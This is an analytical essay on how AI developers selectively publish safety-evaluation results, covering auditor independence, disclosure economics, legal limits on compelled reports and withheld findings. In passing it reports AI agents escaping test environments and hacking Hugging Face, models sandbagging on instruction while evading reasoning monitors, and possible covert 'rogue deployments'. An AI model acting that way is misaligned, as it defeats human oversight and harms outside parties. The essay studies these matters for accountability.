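The most informative case so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and a wide range of nonpublic information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which nonpublic information it could disclose. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it highly robust.

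The companies could not veto that conclusion because their agreements gave them no right to approve the public report. Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit some evaluation reports for approval. This time, METR gave the companies notice by sending them a draft a week before publication. In response, it made minor changes to correct details or add information.

Each company could, however, remove or anonymise any nonpublic information about itself. Taken literally, this includes METR's own test results on an unreleased model. Each company could also leave the project silently, for any reason, until it had approved some of its nonpublic information for the report.

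METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says that it left out nothing else important to those conclusions, but that the companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without any note in the text. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's word that these unmarked omissions are not important to its conclusions.

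Because companies may withdraw silently, one with bad news can hide among those with no news, as in Dye's model of disclosure. Readers of METR's report see four names but cannot tell whether a fifth company withdrew or was never involved. Charnock and colleagues discuss a remedy that would let a company block the findings but still require publication of the assessment's purpose and dates. Readers could then treat a missing report as a warning.

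METR is unusually frank about pressures that did not come from its contract. It says its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the project's design and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a customer or regulator might want them. METR stands by its conclusions and thinks future assessments need clearer disclosure standards.

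| | What the developer can keep out | What readers learn about omissions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies | Any of its own nonpublic information | A note if METR judged the omission highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms | A discussion of how significant the redactions are |
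| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, and staff statements that neither OpenAI nor Apollo confirms | Apollo may explain how omissions affect its conclusions |
| SecureBio's general terms | Confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings | Whether redactions materially affect the conclusions |
| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Narrowly defined sensitive information, but not unfavourable findings | Whether redactions are material to the conclusions |

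### Why the evidence matters as well as the verdict

Editorial control would be less useful if evaluators published only an overall judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues that they should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind it. She notes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, so an auditor adds little by certifying them. Cotra would rather have outside evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do, and let readers form their own views.

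Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to do privately because competitors face social and legal obstacles to sharing information. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from fast development, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator and advertise its findings.

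The last of these bears most directly on selective publication. If outsiders can see only that an evaluator was satisfied, they have to trust someone the developer chose instead of the developer itself. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, similarly proposes that evaluators maximise transparency by default and help others repeat their work where feasible. Cotra accepts that protecting intellectual property and limited staff time will always leave gaps. For example, the Hugging Face report included an appendix on methods but not the investigators' prompts or code.

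Publishing the evidence also conflicts with the redaction terms that companies have accepted so far. OpenAI could remove the evidence behind one of Apollo's conclusions and leave the conclusion in, so readers would still get only a verdict.

### Who hires the auditor

When assessments are voluntary, a developer can choose not to invite any outside evaluator. Illinois has partly closed that gap with SB 315, which from 2028 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with their duties under the act. The auditor will have access to unredacted documents and could discover that a company skipped a test promised in its safety framework. But the audit covers only compliance, so a vague framework leaves little to check, and a test that makes little effort to elicit a model's capabilities may comply as well as a thorough one. The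 developer also chooses the auditor.

Several other proposals share that last feature. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than legislators and can update their standards faster. A similar bill in California, SB 813, failed, but Connecticut has passed a law allowing up to five such bodies in a pilot programme.

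The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that verifiers have a financial reason to be lenient when developers select and pay them. If a developer can choose among five verifiers, the strictest may get no customers. The institute would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger charges too little and later pays the claims, while one that exaggerates the danger loses the customer to a competitor. Insurers therefore have a financial reason to estimate the danger accurately, which an auditor on a fixed fee lacks.

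Insurers of AI developers may also value precautions that benefit more than one customer. The Institute for Law & AI compares these insurers to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. Fireproofing one house protects the houses around it, so the insurer gains more from the work than the owner does. An insurer that covers several AI developers could have a similar reason to pay for better tests for dangerous capabilities.

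The plan depends on courts holding developers responsible for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably will not work without liability, since a company that owes nothing for an accident has nothing to insure. Lawmakers would therefore struggle to combine mandatory insurance with a broad legal shield of the kind Ball proposes. Insurers also have less incentive to prevent very large disasters, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion.

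For selective publication, the larger drawback is that an insurer has no obvious reason to publish its test results. Its knowledge of a customer's model is commercially valuable, and its contract would probably keep the results confidential. Mandatory insurance could produce a more honest assessment than a developer-paid audit, but the public might see at most the premium.

### When the developer picks the moment

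Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may commission voluntary reviews when they expect good results, a problem that better evaluators cannot solve. Suppose half of 20 companies have sound safeguards, half have weak ones, and each has a fair idea of which group it is in. If eight companies with sound safeguards and two with weak ones invite evaluators, accurate reviews will find sound safeguards at 80% of the companies reviewed, when the true figure for all 20 is 50%.

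The first two embedded assessments do not fit this pattern well. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research after its models had broken into another company's systems, when a flattering report was unlikely, and METR's work at Anthropic uncovered several weaknesses the company had not known about. But these are only two cases, and outsiders cannot tell how many reviews the companies decided against.

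A fixed schedule would prevent the developer from choosing when reviews happen, but it would also give the developer time to prepare for them. Charnock and colleagues also consider unannounced visits, which inspectors use in food and drug manufacturing, and reviews after specified events such as a serious incident or a large jump in ability. They prefer evaluators who stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. US regulators already use resident inspectors in other industries, including at least two at each nuclear plant.

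### Evaluators who need to be invited back

The longer permanent on-site evaluators work beside a company's staff, the more they may come to share its outlook, and the more they lose if it ends the arrangement. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' off-site colleagues review the findings. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 more sharply for having no way to address the pressure that the prospect of future access puts on current work. METR's account of its own restraint suggests that even an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome conclusion faces this pressure.

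Government evaluators also depend on developers for access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a problem with that model's cybersecurity safeguards, which OpenAI said it had fixed. The UK's AI Security Institute could not properly run the tests it needed to verify the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed. Although the institute did not need OpenAI's money, it still depended on timely access to a working copy of the right model.

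The AI Evaluator Forum proposes protecting evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and guaranteeing that their funding continues after an unflattering report. It also wants several evaluation organisations working inside each company, free to say where they disagree. That would help if one of them were too friendly to the company, but all of them could still fear losing access. A legal right of access would address that fear directly. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses it, since it generally requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. SB 315 guarantees that an auditor will come each year, but not that the same one will return after a critical report.

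### Whether findings change anything

Independent findings might also be ignored, even when they are accurate and public. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the largest attempt to find out whether this happens. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which the researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

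They then looked for evidence that companies had acted. Of 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response on the public record. The researchers also found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but binding action in only one case.

Companies may have acted on some of the 154 warnings that these figures count as having no response. A response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company itself had to document it publicly and attribute it to the finding. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or whose fix appeared only in the evaluator's report, would count as not having responded. Companies have ordinary reasons not to announce a fix, since doing so tells attackers where the weakness was and may help someone suing over earlier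 harm. They may also have solved the problem with a general improvement in the next model, or concluded that the evaluator was wrong.

The 86% is still hard to dismiss, because a company that has fixed a known danger would often benefit from saying so. These findings were also already public, which weakens the argument for secrecy. But the study relied on public documents, which can't show whether a company fixed a problem quietly or neglected it. Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects the rest, with regular progress updates. Evaluators still working inside the company could then check whether the fixes worked.

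## The case for leaving publication mostly to developers

A developer's staff know the most about its model's test results, including which scores are reliable, which details would help an attacker and which tests have stopped being useful. Some people therefore want developers to decide most of what the public sees, subject to the ordinary law against fraud. The pure form of this position would mean repealing California's SB 53. A milder version would keep today's laws, which require only summaries, and reject the fuller disclosure and outside control that others want.

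### Reputation and the risk of boilerplate

Developers wrote long system cards before any law required them, and cards such as GPT-6 Astra's still give far more detail than the summaries SB 53 requires. A company may publish this much because large customers want to know what they are buying, or because a less detailed report would look bad beside a competitor's.

Fixed rules could make these reports worse. California can penalise misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so every optional paragraph is one more statement the company's lawyers may have to defend. Their safest advice is to publish only what the statute lists, in wording the company has used before.

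The drug industry made a similar case in 2005, when Congress was considering a compulsory registry of clinical trials. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) quotes a spokesman for the industry's American trade group, who wanted Congress to wait and "see if the voluntary efforts are going to work". Those efforts included voluntary registries, where a company could list a trial as it began. The paper explains that such registries achieve little because companies have no reason to use them. If a company registers a trial and then publishes nothing, doctors suspect that the trial went badly. If it runs the same trial without registering it, doctors can't distinguish it from a company that ran none. The paper also cites a review of antidepressant trials on file with the US drug regulator, in which 36 of the 37 trials that the regulator considered positive were published,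 compared with 3 of the 36 that it considered negative or questionable.

Competition between AI developers does not clearly reward openness either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face whose weights anyone can copy. Nearly all had a model card, but a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related terms its card contained. The developer's identity mattered more, and Meta and Google generally covered more safety topics than Alibaba's Qwen team. Counting terms is a crude measure, since a card can mention biological weapons without reporting a test, and people who download free models may care less about safety than a bank that pays for Astra. But the study also found plenty of boilerplate in these cards, which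 mostly fall outside the disclosure laws. Safety sections often warned that a model might produce harmful content without explaining how anyone had tested it.

Reputation may explain why the best-known companies publish a lot, but it gives little assurance that others will. A legal minimum need not stop a company from publishing more, especially if the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, as SB 53 does.

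### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

A duty to publish could leave the public knowing less. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, accept that consumers benefit when firms must share what they already know, but argue that firms investigate their products' risks more when they may keep bad news to themselves. This extra knowledge can make voluntary disclosure better for society.

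The logic goes back to *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984), a working paper behind their 1985 article. In this model the developer chooses whether to test, and the disclosure rule affects that choice, whereas in Dye's model chance determines whether the developer has a result.

Suppose a developer's safety score is equally likely to be 20, 50 or 80, and the developer can learn which only by running a cheap test. It has no duty to publish the result, and readers cannot see whether it ran the test. If readers assume that a silent developer has not tested, they estimate its score at 50. The developer can then test in secret, publish an 80 and hide anything lower. Readers' estimate will be 80 a third of the time and 50 otherwise, an average of 60, so the developer gains by testing.

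Readers can also work out that the developer will test, so they assume that a silent developer scored 20 or 50, and lower their estimate to 35. A developer that scored 50 then publishes, and only those that scored 20 stay silent. A developer that has not tested now looks as bad as one that scored 20, because it cannot prove that it has no result. It therefore tests, and readers learn the result.

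Now suppose the law requires any developer that has tested to publish its score, and developers obey. Readers then know that a silent developer has not tested, so they return to an estimate of 50. A test would produce 20, 50 or 80, which also average 50, so the developer would pay for the test and gain nothing on average. It therefore doesn't test, and readers lose the information the rule was supposed to reveal.

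A developer might even refuse a free test. If a score of 20 also forced it to delay the launch and build expensive safeguards, that score might be as bad for it as a fall to 0. Testing would then be worth about 43 on average, compared with 50 for not testing. SB 53 creates a version of this incentive, since a developer that promises fewer assessments in its framework has fewer results to summarise.

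### What economists found when they modelled drug trials

Dahm and his co-authors apply similar reasoning to a company deciding whether to run a trial of a drug already on sale. They distinguish a registry, which reveals that a trial exists, from a results database, which reveals the trial's findings.

An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. A drug has a 50% chance of being as good as its rival, and a trial has an 80% chance of settling the question. The company's profit is $100 million multiplied by the square of the probability that doctors assign to the drug being as good. It earns $100 million if doctors are certain the drug is as good and $25 million if they think the chance is 50%.

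Out of ten such trials, on average four will be positive, four negative and two inconclusive. With no rules, companies publish only the four positive results. Of the six drugs with no published result, one is as good as its rival. Doctors who expect companies to run trials therefore put the chance that an unpublished drug is as good as its rival at one in six, and the company selling it earns about $2.8 million. The last column of the table shows the most a company would pay for a trial under each rule.

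| Rule | Expected profit with a trial, before its cost | Profit without a trial | Most the company would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, and doctors expect a trial | $41.7 million | $2.8 million | $38.9 million |
| Compulsory registry only | $41.7 million | $25 million | $16.7 million |
| Compulsory registry with a voluntary results database | $45 million | $25 million | $20 million |
| Voluntary results database only, and doctors expect a trial | $45 million | $0 | $45 million |

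A registry cuts the incentive to test because a company that ran no trial can prove that it ran none and keep its $25 million. Without a registry, doctors who expect a trial treat an empty entry in the database as a sign that the trial failed, so the company has to run one to avoid that impression. If profits rose in a straight line with doctors' confidence, a company facing a compulsory registry would not run a trial even if it were free.

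The last row gives probably the best theoretical argument for leaving publication to developers. If developers have a standard place to post full results, and readers assume the worst about anything missing, the public gets more tests as well as honest reports. But this requires readers to know when to expect a test. When doctors cannot judge that, Dahm and colleagues find that neither having no rules nor combining a compulsory registry with a database is clearly better, although they cautiously favour the combination. Most readers of system cards do not know which tests a developer ran, so they are closer to these less informed doctors.

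Other models also give mixed answers. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) finds that a company does more research when outsiders cannot see how much it has done, because it has to prove that it is hiding nothing. Mandatory disclosure can then reduce useful research, but it becomes more attractive where companies do withhold evidence. Herresthal, an economist at the University of Bonn, compares hidden and observable testing when the decision maker wants a higher safety standard than the tester. If the decision maker already leans towards keeping the product, hidden testing can help both sides when they disagree strongly about safety, but it hurts the decision maker when they nearly agree. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) studies fines for hiding results and concludes that the best enforcement policy may tolerate some selective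 reporting, because stricter enforcement discourages companies from looking for information.

### Requiring the tests as well

A law can avoid the problem in Matthews and Postlewaite's argument by requiring the test as well as publication. In the example with scores of 20, 50 and 80, readers would then always learn the score, because skipping the test would no longer be an option. Setting the standard centrally may also help. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve on the outcome by raising the standard for passing.

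A developer required to run a test still decides how much effort to put into it. The duty to test therefore works best alongside rules on elicitation or an outside evaluator who can check that effort.

Developers also have reasons to test that do not depend on publicity. They need to know which safeguards a model requires, and a customer or a court may later ask what they knew. Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary and mandatory disclosure would have the same effect if firms had to pay for all the harm their products caused, whether or not they had been careless. But American law does not generally hold AI developers to that standard.

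Evidence from medicine is encouraging for disclosure rules. Wang, of the University of Hong Kong, found that the number of new trials rose a year after the United States extended mandatory reporting of trial results from approved products to unapproved ones, and that it stayed higher. The increase came from trials of existing drugs rather than novel ones, apparently because companies learned from each other's failures. A summary of related research by NEOMA, a French business school, also describes companies using competitors' results to choose more relevant trials.

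This is evidence that disclosure does not always reduce testing, but disclosure could still reduce testing of AI. Drug companies must keep running trials to get new products approved, whereas an AI developer in the United States needs no such approval. The developer also may not learn anything profitable from a competitor's failed danger test. The drug evidence therefore supports a duty to publish mainly where something else already obliges companies to test.

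### Results that could help an attacker

In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers had results that they judged too dangerous to publish. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on December 5 that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

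They had a good reason to keep the methods secret. A weakness in a widely used algorithm can affect every system that relies on it, and organisations need time to switch to another. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones earlier. Publishing the methods now could help attackers reach systems whose owners take longer to switch.

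The same research can be published when the danger is lower. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither finding affected a system in use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, Anthropic shared the findings with the government and industry partners before publishing them.

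Full publication let outsiders check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up that takes expert effort to check. Even with a machine-checkable proof, someone has to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

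Outsiders could not do this with the findings the companies withheld. On December 2, the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects classified systems, and two other government offices confirmed in a joint statement that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name an algorithm.

The summary did not calm people much. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes an "information vacuum" that filled with fears about banks and large parts of the internet. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected some of the guesses. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure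 company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both of the main kinds of encryption on the web were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the hidden discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, one common type. If he was right, skilled attackers could have made the same inference, so the summary may have alarmed the public and still given attackers a clue.

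Soghoian worries that panic will push organisations into rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems offline. But publishing everything could have been worse than publishing only a summary, because attackers would also have had the method. Some of the harm came from what the summary left out, and a trusted statement of how severe the weakness was might have prevented that harm without revealing how to exploit the weakness.

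### Who should see the details

A tiered system gives different readers different amounts of detail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes one in which developers send safety test results and evidence of dangerous capabilities to government bodies, independent experts and other developers that share their own information. Commercially sensitive details about training would go only to government. The official recipients should be able to keep secrets, understand the results, act on them and judge them impartially.

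The cryptography case shows why impartiality matters. The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it can have its own reasons for keeping a weakness secret. Soghoian argues that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favours secrecy, and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He understands that outside experts have had to promise not to disclose the details they know. They can advise officials but cannot correct a misleading public summary.

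A better rule would require the developer to publish that it found a dangerous ability, when it told an independent body, and how severe that body judged the ability to be. The body could then decide when to release more. Cryptographic secrets of this kind become less dangerous as organisations replace the affected algorithms, but instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous indefinitely. In a few cases, even naming the general type of weakness could help an attacker, so the body would also need the power to delay the public notice.

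Reporting to officials can also discourage testing. If a government responded to an alarming report by restricting or stopping the research, the next developer would have a reason not to test. Johnson notes that Anthropic and OpenAI used their statement to resist calls to limit American companies' work on cryptography, arguing that they test these abilities before release so that defenders have time to act.

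The danger of publishing methods is a good reason to redact them, but a weak reason to let a developer decide alone whether anyone learns of a result. Anthropic and OpenAI did tell the government, so a rule would matter most for a company that told nobody.

### Whether the state can compel a report

The US First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. Calvert (2026), in *The Right Not to Speak*, argues that California violates the right not to speak by making social media platforms display the state's subjective warnings about their dangers. The Trump administration raised a similar concern about AI in a December 2025 executive order, which told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

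Courts are more lenient toward laws that require businesses to state facts than toward laws that require them to state opinions. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can usually require a business to include factual, uncontroversial information in its advertising if the requirement has a reasonable purpose and is not unduly burdensome. Courts disagree about how far this test applies beyond advertising, and compelled statements that it doesn't cover face much stricter review.

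Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, favour the objectors. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it found that the state probably could not make companies assess how their online services might expose children to harmful material. Companies would have given those assessments to the state on request, so keeping a report from the public does not necessarily avoid the constitutional problem.

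The closest AI case concerns training data rather than dangerous capability evaluations. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a California law that makes developers disclose what they used to train their models. A district court refused to block the law, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

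A duty to publish danger test results would be easier to defend than a compulsory warning. Astra's score of 38 correct answers out of 60 is a fact about a product, and OpenAI can publish it without endorsing any of the state's views. A statement that catastrophic risk is "low" is much closer to an opinion. SB 53's requirement to summarise risk assessments covers some facts and some judgements closer to opinion. California could argue that these assessments concern what a product can do, whereas the two laws in the Ninth Circuit cases dealt largely with how companies judge other people's speech.

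If the courts do distinguish facts from opinions, the legally safest rule would require only test lists, scores and methods. A requirement to publish the developer's reasoning and its staff's disagreements, which are part of McCaslin and colleagues' standard, would be more open to legal challenge. An outside evaluator could supply that judgement in its own report, without the state compelling the developer to give an opinion.

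## Whether developers' published results are skewed, and in which direction

New reporting rules would be less urgent if developers already published a fair sample of their results. Critics have found many gaps in system cards, but a report with gaps is not necessarily biased. Suppose developers A and B each run 20 tests for dangerous capabilities and get 10 alarming results and 10 reassuring ones. A publishes five of each, so its readers see the right proportion. B publishes all 10 reassuring results and two alarming ones. B has published more results than A, but its readers will think that one test in six found danger, when half did.

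Measuring selective publication requires comparing the share of its alarming results that a developer publishes with the share of its reassuring ones. If developer A publishes 50% of both, while developer B publishes 20% of the alarming results and 100% of the reassuring ones, only B's published results are skewed toward reassurance. To calculate these shares, one must know how many results of each kind went unpublished. Most research on system cards examines only the cards, so it can detect when a card omits details of a test, but not when it omits the whole test.

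### What three detailed reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports with STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin had helped write. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most of the chemical and biological benchmarks, two of the researchers independently judged whether the developer had met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three researchers then settled any disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent their marks to the companies for comment.

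Between them, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, including eight in full. But no developer came close to meeting 16 for a single test. OpenAI's description of a test on laboratory protocols met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and its description of another biology test met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best description met 11 of 23, and Google's best met 5 of 19.

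All three reports failed the same seven criteria. Most notably, no developer printed a sample question, fully described how its testers had tried to draw out the model's ability, or stated concretely what findings would have proved its conclusion wrong. A developer that doesn't commit to such findings can treat almost any score as reassuring.

For a virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but omitted human experts' scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave the experts' scores but omitted confidence intervals. This looks more like different reporting habits than a common effort to hide bad news. Google's omission did make its model look less dangerous, however, because its chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.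 The comparison on the virology test favours Gemini, because the experts had taken a harder version.

Bowen and colleagues found that omissions made some models look safer and others more dangerous. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place, which made it look safer than it would be after a jailbreak. For Claude 3 and 3.5, Anthropic tested a version that seldom refused and published no results for the version with safeguards, so readers saw results only for the more dangerous one. Outside evaluators had no product to sell, but most of them also tested models only with safeguards on, possibly because developers gave them no other version.

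Neither study can show selective publication, because neither had a list of tests that developers ran but did not publish. Both also cover models that are now old, and Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies that were among the most open.

### Reassuring conclusions from high scores

A developer can publish an alarming score and still play it down. In its report on o3, OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. On three of the four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting it reported, o3 matched or beat human experts, and on the fourth it did so well that OpenAI described the test as nearly saturated. OpenAI concluded that o3 was still below the High threshold but did not explain what score would have put it above. Google ruled out dangerous abilities in Gemini 2.5 Pro without saying what results would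 have changed its conclusion. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous but cleared the smaller Sonnet 4, and mostly did not explain which test results led to those conclusions.

Critics understandably found these reports unconvincing, but the reports included the scores. Any skew was in how the companies interpreted them, and in two of the three cases a reader could have reached a more worrying conclusion from the company's own figures.

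Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, quotes this remark and adds that Karnofsky does not believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. The framework could have required Anthropic to slow down while competitors kept building. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, which should have reduced the pressure on its testers but also removed a promise that outsiders had valued.

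OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra addresses part of the criticism. It gives a pass mark for the tacit-knowledge test, explains where the mark comes from, and reports the score under two ways of counting refusals. OpenAI also reached the alarming conclusion in both biology and cybersecurity, so it had no reassuring conclusion to justify. Elicitation remains a weakness because the company ran the biology test on a version of the model that refused many of the questions. Someone would have to repeat Reed and colleagues' comparison on the 2026 cards to find out whether reporting has improved across the industry.

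### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The most extensive dispute about an assessment that never appeared began with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its duties under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It defines three tiers of increasing danger for every category except manipulation. OpenAI also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach.

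The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards assigned no tiers and had no sections corresponding to the four categories. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that the law lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to follow those rules. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks.

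OpenAI has a partial defence in the wording of its framework. It promised to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and admitted that its approach to manipulation was at an early stage. It promised to publish details of its assessments in system cards or other reports when a model launches, but did not explicitly promise to publish the tiers. Readers can roughly infer the tiers for two categories. The top tier for cyberattacks is worded much like the Critical threshold, which OpenAI said Astra had reached, and the middle tier for weapons closely matches the High threshold in biology.

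Readers cannot do this for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI did publish some relevant evidence. When Astra was instructed to spoil its answers, OpenAI's monitor of the model's reasoning missed most of the spoiled ones. Under the governance framework, subtly underperforming on instruction is an example of Tier 1 behaviour, while Tier 2 includes the ability to evade monitoring of a model's reasoning. The evidence could therefore support either tier, and OpenAI did not say which it had chosen, if any. This was two months after its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

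OpenAI's disclosures do not fit selective publication very well. The company left out every tier, including any that would have been reassuring, and it announced its most alarming rating at the top of Astra's card. Confusion between two overlapping frameworks would explain the omissions at least as well. But the cards would look the same if OpenAI had assessed loss of control and withheld the result because it disliked it.

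Anthropic also has two frameworks. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, Anthropic published a separate compliance document just before SB 53 took effect. That document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The company's more detailed promises remain in a voluntary policy that the law does not enforce.

The Midas Project had also accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity without adding some safeguards that its framework seemed to require. The company told Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that those safeguards applied only to a model that could also operate independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. Gallagher objects that OpenAI had acknowledged having no robust way to test for that ability. If so, OpenAI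 had resolved its uncertainty in the direction that let it release the model sooner, but it had also disclosed enough in the system card for a watchdog to complain.

### More than 80 incidents, of which 27 were public

California has since sued OpenAI, though over its handling of the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and filed the suit on November 16. The suit's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. No official appears to have ruled on the missing risk tiers.

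The lawsuit has nonetheless produced the best available evidence of withholding. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that the company publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and of answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

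If these figures are right, the public learned of about a third of the incidents. The incidents occurred during tests and are not themselves test results, but they come from the same kind of work and carry the same risk of embarrassment. The count is valuable because it includes incidents the company did not publish, and studies of system cards have no comparable count.

The totals still don't show how OpenAI chose which incidents to announce. It may have announced the serious ones and left out dozens of trivial ones, or the reverse. In August it published a long report on the worst known case and acknowledged that its models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent.

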